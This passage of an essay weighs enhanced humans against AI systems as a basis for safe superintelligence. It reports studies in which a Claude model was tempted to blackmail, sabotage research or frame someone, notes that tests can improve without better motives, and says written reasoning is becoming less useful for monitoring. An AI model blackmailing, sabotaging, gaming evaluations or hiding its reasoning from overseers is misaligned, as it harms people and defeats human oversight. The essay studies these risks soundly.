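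Dai's evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Tao may have considered the risk and disagreed about its size, or decided that he could do more good in mathematics. A person can have excellent judgement and different priorities. It's also hard to predict how someone far above 145 would behave from people slightly above it. Even so, the objection identifies a risk that a test of Maria's values would miss. She could keep all her kindness and still lead everyone into a disaster by misjudging which danger was most urgent. Poor strategic judgement would do a great deal of harm in a ruler, but little in a researcher working on a problem that others had chosen.

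### Would an AI be a better starting point?

A kind human is kind because of machinery that other humans share, whereas it is much harder to know why an AI behaves well. That is the main reason to prefer Maria. Some researchers, however, think the gap has become small. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic imagines choosing between the idealised values of an average person and those of Claude 3 Opus, one of the company's older AIs. He thinks it would be a close call and that he would probably choose Claude, although he remains very worried about future models. But he compares Claude with a median human, and anyone planning to enhance people would look for someone better. His judgement is also only an impression, since nobody can work out either set of idealised values.

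The AI's other advantage is that its makers can run experiments on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested a Claude model in invented situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. It gave in 22 percent of the time. Training it on about ten thousand examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the figure only to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the figure fell to about 3 percent.

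In the best training material, which looked quite different from the test, a person with an ethical dilemma asked for advice and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. This material worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it improved the model's behaviour more in a separate, broader assessment. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had trained on situations like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations.

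Maria's engineers could run into the same problem. If they adjusted an emulation until it passed their tests of compassion, they might improve its scores without making it much more compassionate. Kutasov and colleagues could discover the problem because they had a second assessment. They could also return to the same model, train it differently, and compare many versions. Maria's engineers could do the same only if she were an emulation, and each version they discarded might be a person.

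By August 2026, AIs were doing some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude retrained other models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as violating people's privacy. The models improved on the chosen tests for all ten without becoming less capable. Anthropic notes that measuring success at alignment is much harder than measuring particular failures, so these results don't show that the retrained models had good motives.

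AIs may not stay easy to inspect, either. Today's AIs learn from training, and nobody can read their values from their code, although one reader in the 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book expected that engineers could trace an AI's values, unlike those of a brain emulation. Until recently, researchers could learn a lot from models' written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this reasoning is becoming less informative because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their thoughts. His team at Anthropic is now trying to detect bad intentions from activity inside the models. He also thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

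An AI is easier to correct than Maria, but its makers may not know what their corrections have changed. Maria is more likely to start with good motives, though she would be much harder to correct if she lost them. She would also have a right to resist. Carlsmith wants AIs to accept being switched off or having their values changed, but notes that humans generally refuse both, since for them these would be death and brainwashing. Demanding the same obedience from Maria would mean asking her to give up rights that every other person has.

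Starting with human motives is also less of an advantage in some jobs than in others. If Carlsmith is right that an AI needs only to follow instructions and reject any chance to take control, it can be a useful researcher without human-like motives. Human motives would matter most in a ruler, whose motives would also do the most damage if they changed undetected.

### Is there enough time?

Enhanced children would take about twenty years to grow up, while AI companies release better models every few months. One contributor to the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected AI to match humans in 5 to 20 years and become superintelligent 1 to 10 years later, and guessed that substantial enhancement would take about 50 years. Another thought $200 million to $1 billion might produce the genetic technology in 5 to 10 years. Even on that hopeful estimate, if the children needed 25 years to become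 researchers, they would start work 30 to 35 years after the money arrived, whereas the first contributor's latest date for superintelligence was 30 years away.

Implants and other methods for adults wouldn't require waiting for children to grow up, but they are far from making anyone much cleverer. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement is too slow to outpace AI development, which they say must stop first. They say enhanced researchers would need years or even decades to solve the problem. Their plan therefore depends on an AI ban that lasts most of a lifetime.

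If Maria's doctors waited five years after each of four upgrades to see how she had changed, the checks alone would take twenty years. A government that expected the ban to collapse would have a strong reason to skip them. If the ban looked secure, there would be time for the checks, but unenhanced researchers could also use that time to study alignment, and people might need Maria less.

### What power does to ordinary people

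An upgraded Maria would have to cope with power as well as with a changed brain. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and colleagues reported experiments in which some participants became leaders and decided how to divide real money between themselves and their followers. A leader could take more by choosing an option that left the group as a whole worse off. Leaders did this more often when they had more followers and when they had more options. In a second experiment, people who had scored as more honest beforehand behaved better at first, but they too became more selfish as they continued to exercise power.

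More encouragingly, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that power made people less selfish if being moral was an important part of how they saw themselves, though more selfish if it wasn't. Both studies involved small stakes and short periods, so they are weak evidence about decades of influence over governments. Together they suggest that choosing the right people might help, but that their good behaviour in the first few months wouldn't prove much.

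If Maria became high-handed after ten upgrades and ten years of advising presidents, her friends couldn't easily tell whether her implants or her job had changed her. Removing the implants would not necessarily help. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, which is hopeful about enhancement, concedes that most people today are bad at keeping their values steady when they become powerful.

### Choosing the first people

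Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare choosing the first person to emulate with deciding what sort of god to have. They would advertise worldwide for volunteers between 21 and 65, and exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence. The remaining applicants would take long personality tests. The researchers would look for people who care about others' welfare and are not very interested in power. Finalists would then live with one another and the research team for as long as the project allowed, so that the team could see how they behaved once they stopped trying to impress anyone.

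Screening applicants before enhancement could catch cruelty, instability and an obvious appetite for power. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would abuse great power. If screening rejects 80 percent of those 100 and mistakenly rejects 20 percent of the others, 740 people remain, 20 of them dangerous. The dangerous share falls from one in 10 to one in 37. But nobody could know these percentages in advance. No applicant has ever had that much power, so researchers can't check whether people who do well in the tests go on to use it well. Screening also takes place before the upgrades, so it can't detect what they will do.

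*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes looking for long careers spent helping others, interviewing close friends and relatives, and perhaps measuring facial movements that reveal empathy. One contributor to the discussion, who puts more trust in promises that require sacrifice than in kindness, would look for a record of keeping such promises. That record is hard to fake because the person has to make the sacrifices, and it would exclude people who behave well only when it suits them. The post's author agreed that promises matter, but could name only one person, Yudkowsky, who had clearly shown this kind of commitment.

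A promise is also easier to keep as a doctor than as someone who could reinterpret it without anyone noticing. Suppose Maria promises never to treat patients against their will. After her upgrades, she might be so persuasive that nobody refused. She would have kept her word, but her patients would have lost the protection it was meant to give them. The contributor also raises the idea of making an enhanced person believe in a reward or punishment after everything is over, but admits that this belief would be false. A much cleverer Maria would probably realize that.

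A deeper disagreement is whether anyone should choose who gets enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on starting with people who are visibly altruistic. Benson-Tilsen deliberately rules out that safeguard in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, because he thinks restricting enhancement to good people would be largely unworkable and would justifiably cause conflict. A small government project could select its members carefully, but would concentrate power in whoever ran it. A treatment available to everybody would spread the power, but would give some of it to people any selection panel would have rejected.

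### Checking them afterwards

Small steps give people a chance to stop when something goes wrong. If an implant made Maria as indifferent as Ruth, her friends would probably notice, and her doctors could switch it off before adding another. They would be less likely to notice a gradual change in her motives over many upgrades, or a motive that affected her behavior only once she had power. Reversing a step also depends on people being willing to do it. If Maria were managing an epidemic when her friends became worried, switching off her implant might lead to thousands of deaths, so governments would have an incentive to believe that she was fine.

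If an emulated Maria left an earlier version of herself in charge of undoing changes, that version would know firsthand what she used to care about. It could catch a broken promise that both versions remembered making, but it couldn't check reasoning it couldn't follow. Similarly, a bright ten-year-old asked to approve a hospital's budget could see that it had no money for food, but for most of it she would have to trust whoever explained it to her. The earlier Maria would also have to rely on the later one's honesty, which the upgrades might have changed.

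With a chain of versions, the gap in intelligence at each step would be smaller. The Maria of forty could judge a slightly cleverer one, who could judge the next. But small chances of error would add up, as they do over many upgrades. If each judgement had a 95 percent chance of being right, all ten in a chain would be right only about 60 percent of the time. The earlier versions would also need protection, because the latest Maria would be cleverer than all of them and might not want them to undo her, since to her that could mean dying.

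Relying on a group would guard against one person's peculiarities. Suppose five people have each had upgrades, each has a 10 percent chance of having gone wrong, and decisions need three votes. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three members have gone wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent

However, if the same implant affected them all in the same way, the chance would still be 10 percent. Five copies of Maria would be even worse, because they would also share her original faults. The group would be more useful if its members came from different cultures and had different kinds of upgrade. Feygin and colleagues would choose people from a range of backgrounds, and would prefer to emulate several AI safety researchers at once in case one of them turned bad. Emulating several at once might also give the first enhanced person someone to talk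 to. But if enhanced people understood one another better than anyone else could, they might grow loyal to the group, and a vote among them wouldn't reveal that they had all stopped caring about outsiders.

Using several safeguards together would work better than using one, because they fail in different ways. Selecting who gets enhanced can't reveal what an upgrade does, but upgrading in small steps sometimes can. A group can catch a member whose earlier self has been fooled. Most of these safeguards still depend on honesty, though, and all of them would be weaker against someone far cleverer than their designers. They seem strong enough for a modestly enhanced researcher whose conclusions others can test, but for a radically enhanced ruler they would mostly show that nothing had gone wrong in a way ordinary people could recognise.

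### What everyone else would keep

The last check on Maria is that other people could refuse to go along with her. To do so, they would need to remain able to run hospitals, argue about policy and make decisions without her, and they might stop practising these skills. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that unenhanced people who felt they had no say in the future might lose the values they could no longer act on. Even if Maria honestly asked them what they wanted, they might answer that they wanted whatever she thought best.

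Benson-Tilsen proposes making enhancement available to nearly everyone, so that no small group gets too far ahead. This would help if access spread quickly. But if the main method is changing embryos, everyone already alive would stay unenhanced and would spend their old age in a world run by a much cleverer younger generation. The unenhanced adults could insist on keeping certain decisions for themselves, such as who governs them and what goals a superintelligence should have. They would sometimes decide badly, and Maria might be able to prove it, but they would have to accept those mistakes to keep the power to overrule her if she had changed.
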